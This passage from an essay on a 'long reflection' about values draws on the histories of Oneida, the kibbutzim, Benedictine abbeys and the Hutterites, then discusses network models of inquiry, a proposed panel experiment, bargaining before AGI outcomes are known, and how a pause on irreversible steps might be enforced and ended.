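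Three years later Sosis and Eric Bressler looked at what 83 of these nineteenth-century communes demanded of their members, such as giving up alcohol, meat or contact with outsiders. The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the number of demands made no difference to how long secular communes lasted.

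One explanation is that demands reveal who is committed. *Why aren't we all Hutterites?* (Sosis 2003) gives a simple model of how burdensome a ritual must be to keep out people who want a group's benefits without contributing. Suppose membership is worth 10 to anyone, and the commune prays for three hours a day. For a believer, the burden of praying is equivalent to losing 4, so he joins. For a freeloader, who finds it tedious, it is equivalent to losing 12, so he stays away. But a hard-working person who doubts that anyone hears the prayers might also lose 12 and stay away.

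This doesn't explain why demands failed to help secular communes. Bader and colleagues describe an answer from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. Members of a secular commune can see whether they are getting the better life it promised, but a religious commune promises its main reward after death, so its members can't find out in this life that the promise was false. If Stark and Bainbridge are right, communes last longer when experience can't refute their beliefs, so a commune's survival is a poor sign that its values are good.

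The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied 30 early American communes in 1972 and counted those that lasted at least 25 years as successes. She described six ways in which communes bind their members:

- sacrifice, such as celibacy or giving up tobacco
- investment, usually handing over property that members can't get back
- renunciation of outside ties, and sometimes of family ties
- communion, through shared work, meals and songs
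- mortification, meaning confession and criticism that weaken a person's private sense of self
- transcendence, a feeling of awe towards the leader or the doctrine.

The successful communes used more of these devices. But Bader and colleagues point out that every commune in Kanter's sample that lasted 25 years was religious, although Kanter played down religion. So it is hard to tell how much of the communes' success was due to the devices and how much to the beliefs.

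Bader and colleagues tried to separate such causes in 454 modern communes. Between 1995 and 2000, 86% of the religious communes survived, compared with 78% of the others. After they controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other features, the difference was no longer significant. Owning land multiplied a commune's odds of surviving by about 2.5, and doubling its membership raised them by about 39%. (They report that each 1% increase in membership raised the chance by 60%, but this misreads the logarithm in their model.) Entry fees and shared incomes, which are also costly demands, made no significant difference.

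They concluded that earlier researchers had almost always been wrong to say that religion helps communes survive. That seems too strong. Missing data reduced the analysis to 233 communes, and its best estimate was still that religion raised the odds of survival by about 48%. Controlling for age may also hide part of the benefit. If religion had helped communes survive before 1995, the religious ones would be older, and they were, by about 3.5 years. The directory behind the study also left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the longest-lived communities.

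Survival also doesn't show that a community kept its values. A commune can last by abandoning its founding purpose, or close because its members have learned something. We have to look at particular communities to tell these cases apart. The table lists the conditions in Oneida, a Christian commune in New York State; the Israeli kibbutzim; Benedictine abbeys; and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Protestant sect.

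| | Competition for resources | Status rewards | Time pressure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneida (1848–1881) | None between members, but the commune sold goods | Strong, for spiritual progress | Little until 1879 | Prosecution of its leader |
| Kibbutzim | Little between members until the late 1990s; cities offered skilled members higher pay | Respect for hard work, and prestigious posts | Debt repayments after 1985 | Disease and war early on, later a fall in living standards |
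| Benedictine abbeys | Little between monks | Modest, mainly through office | Almost none | Closure by rulers |
| Hutterite colonies | None between members, but colonies sell farm produce | Modest, since members prize humility | Little | Persecution at times |

### Oneida

John Humphrey Noyes, who founded Oneida in 1848, believed that Christ had returned in the first century and that people could therefore live without sin. His followers, eventually about 300, owned everything together. They regarded every man in the commune as married to every woman, and disapproved of couples who became too attached.

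Members kept each other in line through mutual criticism. One person sat in silence while a committee or the whole community listed their faults. The journalist Charles Nordhoff attended a session in the 1870s and saw a young man turn pale and begin to sweat as the list grew. Critics judged whether members lived up to the doctrine, but never whether the doctrine was true. Noyes himself was largely exempt from criticism.

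Status mattered a great deal. Members ranked one another by spiritual progress, and younger people were supposed to seek the company of those above them. This gave Noyes and other senior men power over whom the young could love, and that power became one of the main grievances against them.

Oneida was also unusually open to outside ideas. It had a good library and sent several of its young men to Yale. Noyes's son Theodore came back a doctor and no longer shared his father's faith. Noyes still made him leader in 1877, but Theodore lasted only months. A group of newer members disputed Noyes's authority while clergymen outside campaigned for his prosecution, and in June 1879 Noyes fled to Canada. The members gave up group marriage that August, and many soon married in the ordinary way. In 1881 they turned the commune into a company, later famous for its cutlery, and divided the shares according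 to what each member had contributed and how long they had belonged.

Members gave up group marriage under pressure, because they feared the law. But they did not return to it when the danger passed, and many younger members had wanted ordinary marriages for some time, so the threat probably affected when the practice ended more than whether it ended. Theodore's loss of faith looks more like learning. He had heard the founder's reasons directly from him and could surely have stated them fairly, but after what he had read, he no longer found them convincing. Once enough members stopped believing that they were living without sin, they also lost their main reason for sharing everything.

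Oneida used nearly all of Kanter's devices, and she counted it as a success. It still lasted only 33 years, and letting its children study probably made it end sooner.

### The kibbutzim

Young Jewish immigrants founded the first kibbutz in 1910, and most of the others date from the 1930s and 1940s. Members owned no private property and received equal shares of the kibbutz's income whatever work they did. Many kibbutzim also raised children in communal houses apart from their parents, partly to teach the children to put the group first.

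This education worked less well than the founders hoped. According to Stanford Magazine, people born on a kibbutz were less zealous about its ideology than those who had chosen to join, so practical considerations mattered more to them. Skilled members could earn more in a city, but members who left could not take a house or a share of the communal property. *The Limits of Equality*, a study of why kibbutzim lasted, finds that productive members were the most likely to leave, but that wealthy kibbutzim lost fewer people and could keep a high degree of equality. Members' loyalty to equality therefore depended partly on what they would lose by leaving.

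From the 1970s, kibbutzim borrowed heavily, mostly to improve their housing. High inflation made the loans easy to repay until 1985, when the government brought inflation down and interest rates rose steeply. Some kibbutzim were left with overwhelming debts, while others were barely affected. More than a fifth of members left between 1983 and 1995. From the late 1990s, most kibbutzim gave up equal sharing and began to pay market wages, with an internal tax to support old and low-paid members.

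Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism*, used this uneven crisis to find out what had changed members' minds. Before the crisis, left-wing parties received over 90% of kibbutz votes, and the kibbutzim that would suffer most voted much like the others. Afterwards, members of the hardest-hit kibbutzim moved further to the right and became more supportive of differential pay. The change lasted more than twenty years.

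Debt-relief agreements with the banks and the government restored members' trust in their leaders within about seven years, but not their support for socialism. This suggests that members had not merely yielded to hardship, since we would then expect their old views to return when it ended. Market wages later moved opinion further away from socialism, though Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that the pay reform accounts for only 11% to 16% of the crisis's total effect. They attribute most of the rest to disillusionment with equality itself.

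Self-interest doesn't fully explain the change either. An earlier draft, *Capitalism with Compassion*, by Abramitzky, Lavy and colleagues (2021), reports that older and less educated members also became more favourable to market wages, although they stood to lose from them. The researchers had not expected this. These members may have changed their minds because they thought their kibbutz could not survive without reform, rather than because they thought market wages were fair.

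Members had also thought about the decision. Changing the pay system required an overwhelming majority, and on average they argued about it for two years. After the reform, their support for equality and joint ownership fell but their support for helping weaker members rose, so they had not simply adopted the values of the cities around them. One man, asked if a community with unequal pay was still a kibbutz, replied: "If people live together and help each other, I think that's a kibbutz!" The founders had treated equality and mutual aid almost as one ideal, but their grandchildren seem to have found that they could keep mutual aid without equality.

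All this makes the kibbutzim the best example of moral learning among these cases, but the evidence that the crisis changed members' views also gives a reason to doubt that they learned from it. To show that the crisis caused the change, Abramitzky and colleagues have to show that its severity was unrelated to what members had believed before. A kibbutz's losses depended largely on how it had financed itself, so two communities with the same values and way of life could come to disagree about equality because one had taken out worse loans. Ordinary businesses with unequal pay also got into trouble when they had borrowed too much, so a kibbutz's losses from debt did not show that equal pay was a mistake.

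The members had better reasons available. Many complained that some people worked hard while others did very little, and one called his kibbutz a "paradise for parasites". They may also have learned from the crisis that skilled people tend to leave a community that shares equally when it is short of money and needs them most. A reasonable member could conclude that equality is hard to sustain among people who are free to leave. But an arrangement can be hard to sustain without being unjust, and it is unclear how many members distinguished between the two.

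In a long reflection with no scarcity, skilled people would have less to gain by leaving, so what the kibbutzim learned might no longer apply. Participants who had adopted the kibbutzim's conclusion would need to remember the conditions that led to it.

### Benedictine abbeys

Benedictine monks follow a rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in the sixth century. They own nothing individually, promise to stay for life, and obey an abbot they elect. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 abbeys for men that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. On average they lasted 463 years, even if we ignore the years before 1000 and count a refounded abbey as a new one.

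19% of the communes that Bader and colleagues could trace closed within five years. At that rate, a commune would last about 24 years on average. The true average may be lower, because they could not trace another 96 communes, many of which had probably closed.

Outside events, such as the Reformation or the seizure of church property in the early nineteenth century, closed 53% of the abbeys. Another 4% closed voluntarily, and 17% are still open. The remaining 26% failed for what Rost and colleagues consider internal reasons, including mismanagement, indiscipline and greed. These include the 6% that became collegiate churches, whose clergy could own property. That change is a fairly clear example of value drift, because few monks would have considered a wish for private wealth a good reason to abandon the rule.

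Rost and colleagues attribute the abbeys' stability to a few simple institutions. A man who wants to join lives in the abbey for some months, spends a year as a novice, and then spends three more years under temporary vows before the other monks vote on admitting him. Full members elect the abbot and decide important business matters. Monks from other abbeys also visit regularly to inspect how the abbey is run, which helps when an abbot and his monks have become lax together. The explanation is plausible, but since the abbeys all had similar institutions, the data don't show how long an abbey without them would have lasted.

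The monks' way of life did change. They argued about how much time to give to prayer, reading and work, and in some periods individual monks accumulated a lot of property. But reformers could always appeal to a text that everyone had promised to obey. In the fifteenth century, for example, a movement that began at Melk in Austria brought Bavarian abbeys such as Tegernsee back to stricter practice. The rule pulled each abbey back, as selection was supposed to do in the earlier model of drift, but towards whatever Benedict had written, including any mistakes he had made.

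Monks who came to disagree with their monastery's teachings usually had to leave. Ambrosius Blarer was prior of Alpirsbach, a Benedictine abbey in the Black Forest, when he began to read Luther. He left in 1522 and became a Protestant preacher. In 1534 the duke of Württemberg brought him back to the duchy to help introduce the Reformation, and the abbey closed soon afterwards. Rost and colleagues attribute such closures to outside forces, which is accurate for most of the monks. But Blarer had also been persuaded by an argument, and the abbey had no way to learn from it except through his departure.

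Abbeys also have an advantage over kibbutzim because monks have no children to persuade to share their values. Parents used to give small children to monasteries, but this custom had largely died out by the end of the twelfth century, and since then nearly everyone has joined by choice. An abbey can accept the few people who already find its life attractive and leave the rest of society to raise the next generation. Humanity as a whole cannot do this during a long reflection, because it has no outside population to recruit from.

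### The Hutterites

The Hutterites usually have many children and have kept most of them in the faith. They began in Moravia in 1528 as Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise only people old enough to choose. They share property because the first Christians in Jerusalem did. About 50,000 Hutterites now live in more than 500 farming colonies, mainly on the plains of Canada and the northern United States.

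A colony divides when it reaches about 150 people. Its members save for years, buy land and build a new settlement. Traditionally, they form two groups of families with a similar mix of ages and skills, everyone packs, and they draw lots to decide which group will move, so no faction can send another away. Division also keeps colonies small enough that everyone has useful work and neighbours can notice if someone is drifting away from the community.

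Hutterite children learn German and scripture in the colony's own school, alongside ordinary lessons. They choose baptism as adults, often in their early twenties, after years of instruction. Ministers traditionally read out sermons written in the seventeenth century instead of writing their own. This is very effective at preventing small changes from accumulating, but it also leaves ministers no way to introduce new interpretations of a passage.

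Even so, the Hutterites have twice given up common property, first in the late seventeenth century, after decades of war and persecution, and again in 1819, when they were living in the Russian Empire. Both times, people who took the old teachings seriously later restored it. In the 1760s these were mainly Lutheran refugees from Carinthia, in what is now Austria, who had met the few remaining Hutterites and learned about their way of life. In 1859 a preacher and blacksmith named Michael Waldner restored it again.

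The losses look like drift, since poverty and fear are not reasons to think Christians should own property separately. The restorations look more like learning, because the people behind them had experienced private property, considered the founders' reasons and accepted them. People can return to an old view through moral learning, provided someone has kept a record of why others once held it.

The Hutterites' stability over the last 150 years is harder to classify. Young Hutterites constantly hear the reasons for their way of life, but they rarely hear the best case against it. Some leave, and a number of those return, so the community knows something of life outside. But anyone who leaves gives up their home, work and most of their friends, so staying is only weak evidence that the majority who stay agree with the way of life.

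The Hutterites kept their values when they were in danger, at least in the twentieth century. In 1918 two brothers, Joseph and Michael Hofer, died after the American army imprisoned them for refusing to serve. Most of the colonies moved to Canada, and the Hutterites remained pacifists. They now honour the brothers as martyrs, which must make it harder for a young member to ask whether pacifism is correct.

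### Preserving an answer or looking for one

Larks and Dai were right that norms can drift when a community shelters its members, but the abbeys and colonies show that people can limit this drift for centuries without letting badly run communities starve. However, many of their methods would damage an open inquiry.

Sacrifice is one example. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some students go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. The discussion was deliberately dull, yet these students rated it more highly than students who had joined easily did. Someone who has given up marriage and property for a creed has a much stronger motive than those students had to keep believing it was worth it. A long reflection needs people who can admit after forty years that they were wrong, so it should avoid making that admission too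 painful.

Seclusion has a similar drawback. Oneida's library and the time its young men spent at Yale exposed its doctrine to criticism, and the doctrine did not survive. The Hutterites' schools and old sermons protect their beliefs much better, but they would do so equally well whether the beliefs were true or false. In the discussion experiments, people needed others who disagreed with them to find their mistakes.

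Monasteries limit doubt, and this is the practice that conflicts most directly with the purpose of a long reflection. A monastery can reasonably turn away a novice who doesn't believe in God, since he has misunderstood what he is joining. If the people in charge of a long reflection could turn away anyone who rejected the prevailing theory of value, everyone left would soon agree, and there would be no way to tell whether their agreement was justified.

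The monks and the Hutterites set out to live by moral beliefs they already held, so it would be unfair to fault them for not looking for new ones. But their long histories don't prove that calm and security produce wise moral inquiry.

The histories we know about are also a biased sample. Suppose that 200 communities each have a 2% chance of closing every year, whatever their beliefs and customs. About 27 would remain after a century. Visitors might credit their survival to praying together, having strict founders or dividing land by lot, when it was only luck. Luck can't easily explain the large gap in survival that Sosis found between religious and secular communes, and Rost and colleagues counted abbeys that closed as well as those that lasted. But the Benedictines and the Hutterites are themselves survivors. In the early Middle Ages many monasteries followed other rules, such as that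 of the Irish monk Columbanus, which Benedict's gradually replaced. Of the roughly 1,250 Hutterites who emigrated to the United States in the 1870s, only about a third settled in colonies. The rest took farms of their own, and most of their descendants joined other churches.

Some of the devices could still be useful if they protected the habits of inquiry instead of its conclusions. The three hours of daily prayer in the commune example were as burdensome for doubters as for idlers. A long reflection could instead require something that idlers would dislike but doubters wouldn't, such as spending two years learning the strongest arguments against one's own opinions. Outside inspectors, like those who visit Benedictine abbeys, could check that members were still free to disagree. The inspectors would have to come from communities with different views, or they might miss the same problems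 as the members.

A tradition can also preserve disagreements. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 AD, often records rabbis' opinions that the majority overruled. It explains that a later court may want to rely on them. Monks in the Gelug school of Tibetan Buddhism train for many years through formal debates, in which one monk defends a position while another tries to trap him in a contradiction. Both customs have lasted for centuries, so people can pass on a practice of arguing as well as a set of beliefs.

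But the rabbis took it as given that God's law was binding, and the monks take their commitment to Buddhism as given when they debate. Their arguments may have lasted partly because they agreed on these things. People in a long reflection would have less common ground. They would need to care about the inquiry enough to teach it to their children, while allowing the children to conclude that their parents had conducted it badly.

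## Running, comparing and ending the process

A monastery puts all its members under much the same conditions, but a court doesn't. The lawyers gain money and reputation by winning, the judge draws the same salary whoever wins, and the jurors vote in private and go home. A long reflection could likewise expose people to rivalry, esteem or deadlines in some kinds of work and shelter them in others. (Ord would rather have no formal structure, but custom could do much of this without one.)

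### Finding, criticising, judging and deciding

Suppose people are reflecting on whether farmers should be allowed to raise billions of insects for food. Some have to find the relevant arguments, others attack them, others judge how strong they are, and others decide what the law will be in the meantime.

The case for status rewards is strongest when the task is finding new arguments. A philosopher who spends five years on whether flies feel pain will probably discover nothing, but if she does discover something, everyone can use it. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes such exploration as a public good, which people tend to undersupply because the explorer does the work and the whole group benefits. Esteem for new arguments gives the explorer some reward for that work, as it did in Kitcher's model. Deadlines and danger are of little use here. Structural biologists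 did worse work when they raced, and the Hughes investigators did well with long grants and a lenient first review.

A contest of arguments needs critics. In experiments, groups solved a logic puzzle that nearly everyone failed alone, and real dissenters stimulated more original thought than appointed ones. An insect farmer and an animal campaigner would probably each find flaws that a neutral reader missed. Credit for finding errors gives other people a reason to look for them too. A deadline for authors to reply also helps, since otherwise they can ignore their critics. But critics should not have to risk their jobs, as Lysenko's critics did.

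There is little reason to impose any of the four conditions on judges, apart from a deadline for reporting. Esteem for reaching a particular verdict encourages judges to agree with whoever awards it. Money didn't help the students in Nairobi with problems they misunderstood, and the farmer's money would bias him towards one answer. The best judges would probably be people chosen by lot, who answer in private and have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know.

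Pressure makes more sense when people have to make a decision. While they wait, either the insects may be suffering or the farmers are losing their living for no reason, so it is reasonable to set a deadline for a provisional law. It also helps if some of the people deciding will live under the law, because they may notice harms that others overlook. Different regions could try different laws, as long as each can repeal its own.

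Keeping these jobs apart would be difficult. Someone who has studied flies for five years understands the evidence better than a person chosen last week. A judge who hopes to become a famous philosopher may try to please famous philosophers. By convention, English judges don't return to practice as barristers, which removes a similar temptation. A long reflection could apply the same rule to permanent judges, or choose new ones by lot for each question and accept that they will know less.

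### How much should groups talk to each other?

A long reflection could set many groups to work on the same question. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Zollman showed how problems can arise when such groups tell each other everything they learn.

Four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one, which is in fact better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. Both get a misleading result, which has a 60% chance of occurring if the new treatment is worse and a 40% chance if it is better. The chance that both get such a result is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If all four researchers hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is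 better, so nobody tests it again, and the group never finds out that it was wrong.

If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56%. She would have run another test, and the group might have recovered.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. Everyone saw all the results in some groups, while researchers in others formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings took longer to settle on a treatment but more often chose the better one. When only one researcher was still testing the better treatment, a highly connected group of six was almost three times as likely as a sparsely connected one to abandon it in the next round.

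Philosophers often cited this as a reason to limit communication. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other parameter values and found that the benefit occurs only in a small range of them. Zollman had set the old treatment's success rate at 50% and the new one's at 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefited less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. However, the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, while the connected group took 20.

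Limiting communication therefore helps when there are few researchers, little data and not much difference between the options. A long reflection would have plenty of people. But evidence about values is scarce and hard to interpret, and it may be difficult to tell a good theory from a slightly better one, so limiting communication could still help with some moral questions. Speed would also matter less, because a reflection that lasts for centuries could use a process 100 times slower than one that takes a few weeks.

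Still, as Rosenstock and colleagues point out, it would be odd to hide good evidence when there is so little of it. A group could instead make sure a few stubborn people keep working on the unpopular option, or demand more evidence before giving it up. Either approach would have saved the new treatment without withholding evidence from anyone.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. In a 2008 study that Rosenstock and colleagues cite, less connected groups seemed to do better on difficult searches. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes a later experiment by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups did better even on complex problems. Mason and Watts thought this was because people copied each other only partly and inaccurately, which kept enough variety in the group.

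It also matters whether people share their evidence or only their conclusions. Suppose you draw two blue marbles and one red from a bag, and have to say which colour you think is more common in it. Three people before you, who also drew three marbles each, have all said red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels your evidence, and the second may have had some evidence for red too. You sensibly say red, and so does everyone after you, even if most of their marbles are blue. If everyone had announced their marbles instead, the group would have noticed that most were blue.

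A wish to fit in makes this worse. In the simulations in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), conformity generally made people less likely to choose the successful option. The paper also raises the possibility that scientists learn from everyone's evidence but care about agreeing only with a small circle. A long reflection should aim to share evidence freely, with as little pressure as possible to agree with anyone.

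But groups that never share their conclusions can go on favouring a theory that another group's evidence counts against. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated a dispute about combustion between the oxygen theory and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Eight simulated researchers paid attention only to how much gas a burning substance absorbed, and eight only to its change in weight, which favoured the oxygen theory. When the two groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group went on favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

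In this model, support for a theory reflects evidence that a researcher has accumulated, but in practice it may also reflect fashion. The safest order is probably for each group to reach its own conclusion, record it with its reasons, and only then read the others' conclusions.

### What agreement between groups shows

Recording conclusions separately also makes it possible to count them. Suppose eleven groups answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right about 75% of the time if the groups work independently, but only 60% of the time if ten of them copy the first.

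Groups that never meet can also make the same mistake. Suppose a shared assumption leads every group to the wrong answer on one question in five, and each group independently has a 75% chance of being right on the others. Each group is still right 60% of the time (0.8 × 75%).

| | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right | If all 11 agree, they are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | 75% | 98% | 99% |
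| Groups that copy the first | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Groups with a shared false assumption | 77% | 80% | 14% |

The last column may be surprising. Eleven groups that are each right three-quarters of the time will hardly ever all be right together, so when they do all agree, the shared assumption is the likelier explanation. More reliable groups would raise the figure: if each had a 99% chance of being right on ordinary questions, a unanimous answer would be right 78% of the time. But if the groups suddenly all agree on a difficult moral question, people should look for something they have in common, such as their schooling or the AI system they consult.

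In Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, this is a general problem of scientific life. As scientists share more methods, data and collaborators, they trust one another's findings more, while the findings become less likely to hold up in genuine replication. Eleven groups from different religions and with different ways of life would therefore be worth more than 101 from one university. (The percentages assume that moral questions have right answers.)

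### A trial of status and deadlines

Separate panels could also test the conditions themselves, as the economists Hung and Plott did in an experiment with marbles that Zollman mentions. They varied whether participants earned money by being right themselves, by belonging to a group whose majority was right, or by agreeing with others. Participants behaved differently depending on the rule.

A trial on moral questions might use 120 panels of 12 people chosen by lot. The organisers would randomly assign each panel to one of three conditions: no credit, public credit for finding errors, or public credit for backing the view that most panels end up holding. Within each condition, half the panels would have four weeks and half would have six months, making six groups of 20 panels.

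All the panels would discuss the same issue, such as insect farming, using a file of arguments in which the organisers had hidden ten flaws, some false facts and some contradictions. The organisers could count how many flaws each panel found without knowing the right answer about insects. Members would also privately record their own verdicts at the start, at the end and a year later, and list the best arguments against those verdicts. Half the members of each panel would see the final question worded differently, to check whether irrelevant wording affected their answers.

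Giving panels credit for finding errors would pass the test if they found clearly more of the flaws and could state more objections to their own views, without being more sensitive to wording. If panels credited for agreement converged without finding more flaws, that would support the fear that status produces conformity, but if they also found more flaws, the fear would look exaggerated. A short deadline would be harmless if the four-week panels did as well as the six-month ones on all these measures.

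The trial would have enough panels to detect fairly big effects. Suppose the panels find five flaws on average, with a standard deviation of two. Comparing 40 panels under one kind of reward with 40 under another would reliably detect a difference of about 1.3 flaws. It would probably miss a difference of half a flaw, which could still matter over centuries. The organisers would also have to choose flaws that are obvious once somebody points them out, so the trial would reveal little about the subtle mistakes that worry people most. The trial could offer only a few months of minor credit, which is a much weaker reward than a lifetime of fame.

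### Agreeing before anyone has won

Groups can reason well and still have to bargain with each other, and what they can agree on depends on when they bargain. Christiano pointed out that two parties might talk at a comfortable pace while their AI systems compete as fast as they can. Before the parties reach an agreement, it may become clear that one has far more power. Both would have liked to promise each other respect at the start, when neither knew who would win, but the winner no longer has a selfish reason to do so.

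Suppose Bob and a rival each have an even chance of ending up with 90% of the world's resources and leaving the other with 10%. Each values a share at the square root of its percentage, so extra resources matter less to someone who already has a lot. Winning is worth 9.5 and losing 3.2, an average of 6.3. An even split is worth 7.1 to both, so they should agree to one before they know who will win. Once Bob has won, he refuses because an even split would leave him 2.4 worse off.

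If they wait until Bob has a 90% chance of winning, he expects 8.9 and won't accept an even split. He would accept 80%, which is worth slightly more than that to him. Alice would also gain, because 20% is worth 4.5 to her and she expects only 3.8 without a deal. So a deal is still possible, but Alice gets much less from it.

finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, compares such agreements to insurance, which nobody will sell you after lightning has struck your house. Once the uncertainty is gone, so is the chance of a deal.

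A full agreement takes time, however, and Alice and Bob could settle on the wrong one if they rush. Christiano therefore suggested a minimal agreement. They could promise not to look at the result of the competition until they have worked out something better. Or they could agree to divide resources long after the competition ends, based on a very accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to without seeing the result. He called these approaches weird and had no settled answer.

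Both require the winner to keep a promise. In 2024, Aldred looked for work on how a country leading in AI could convince others that it would share power after building superintelligence, and found none on that exact question. If Bob can break the agreement without losing anything, Alice can rely only on his good intentions.

Some deals could damage the reflection. The essay's fuller text at Forethought describes trades in which people get more influence if a particular moral view proves correct, perhaps with an advanced AI system that both sides trust as referee. Suppose Alice will receive most of the galaxy if liberty is the highest value, and Bob will receive it if equality is. Each now has an enormous stake in the verdict, which brings competition for resources back into the deliberation. An early agreement on fair treatment, whatever the verdict, avoids this.

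### Who would enforce the pause?

Keeping such promises for centuries needs some kind of enforcement, and in 2021 Hanson argued that it would need far more than advocates of the long reflection admit. Because people share technologies, desires and expectations, many of their small choices move in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Nobody voted to rebuild American cities around the car, for example, but reversing that now would be extremely expensive. To stop all such changes, somebody would have to supervise ordinary life everywhere. Hanson thought this would require much stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to world government.

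Ord wants to restrict only radical steps and has said he would prefer the bare minimum of binding international rules. A few steps do seem different in kind from building roads. Because the universe is expanding, a probe that leaves fast enough will eventually be beyond the reach of anything sent after it. If it can copy itself and use the resources of other galaxies, no later government can call it back. A ban on launching such probes would leave people free to change nearly everything else.

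Even this narrow ban would need to work everywhere, since a single launch could defeat it. Inspectors would need access to every place where someone might build a probe, and a government with that much access could easily use it to watch its critics. Other restrictions would be harder to defend. If researchers learned how to stop ageing, few people would agree to die at 90 while philosophers spent 1,000 years considering whether immortality was good. Hanson's objection is very strong against a pause on everything hard to undo, and weaker, though still serious, against a short list of bans.

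In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubts that people could sustain the process for 10,000 years without harming those who live through it. Many would have to give up things they want for the sake of a distant future, and he expects that only authoritarian institutions could make them do it. He also doubts that people can solve moral philosophy away from the situations in which moral problems arise. Ord's version, in which ordinary life and most technology continue, partly answers this, but it doesn't answer Stocker's question about why people who could manage 10,000 years of shared philosophy would want to stop.

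### When to stop

Hanson shared that last worry. People who had grown up in a world of endless discussion might come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending the discussion required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Consensus among many communities is hard to reach, even if each is very likely to agree. If each of 100 communities independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all of them agree is 37%. With 1,000 communities it is 0.004%. The 1991 protocol that bans mining in Antarctica poses a similar difficulty on a small scale. From 2048 any state with a vote can call a conference to review the protocol, but an amendment will take effect only if all 26 states that had a vote in 1991 ratify it. If that takes more than three years, a state may give notice that it is leaving. A long reflection could hardly allow anyone to leave, because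 whoever left could launch the probes.

Requiring a *supermajority*, such as two-thirds, prevents small groups from vetoing a decision. But it lets most people impose an irreversible choice on the rest, and on everyone born later. A temporary enthusiasm could also carry the vote. If people vote every year and there is a 1% chance of this each time, there is a 63% chance that it will end the reflection within a century. Requiring two votes a generation apart would be much safer, because the enthusiasm would have to last or return.

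A *fixed term with renewal* makes people decide again at regular intervals. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary, which would also limit the damage if the enforcers became oppressive. But a fixed term works badly if people can't agree on renewal. If the restrictions then lapse, anyone who wants to settle space only has to block the vote, and rivals will spend the final years preparing to launch as soon as the term ends. If the restrictions continue, the term isn't really fixed. Nobody knows how long the term should be. If *For A Deep Reflection* is right about how quickly people could reflect with the help of AI, 1,000 years would be far too long.

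With *staged release*, people would lift restrictions one at a time, starting with the steps that are easiest to reverse. They might allow a base on Mars long before a probe to another galaxy. *How to make the future better* suggests that restrictions on space could take an "if… then" form, so that people agree beforehand on what would lift them. Staged release lets people learn from each step. But the first settlers would gain wealth and influence, and would probably use them to press for the next step. Hanson's point about small changes also applies, since a series of steps that each look reversible could together make it impossible to turn back.

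People could also continue until new arguments stopped changing their minds. But opinions settle in a dogmatic society as well as in one that has found the answer, and a faction that wanted to stop could refuse to be persuaded. People could prevent an endless stalemate by agreeing in advance how to divide resources if their views didn't converge, though anyone who liked their share would then have no reason to compromise.

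All these rules have to balance two aims on Forethought's list for viatopia: keeping many futures possible, and making the arrangements that do so hard to overturn. The balance can differ between decisions. A simple majority could be enough to allow something that the next generation can forbid again. For a launch that nobody could call back, it would be reasonable to require a large majority in two votes a generation apart, so that people who were children or not yet born at the time of the first could vote in the second.
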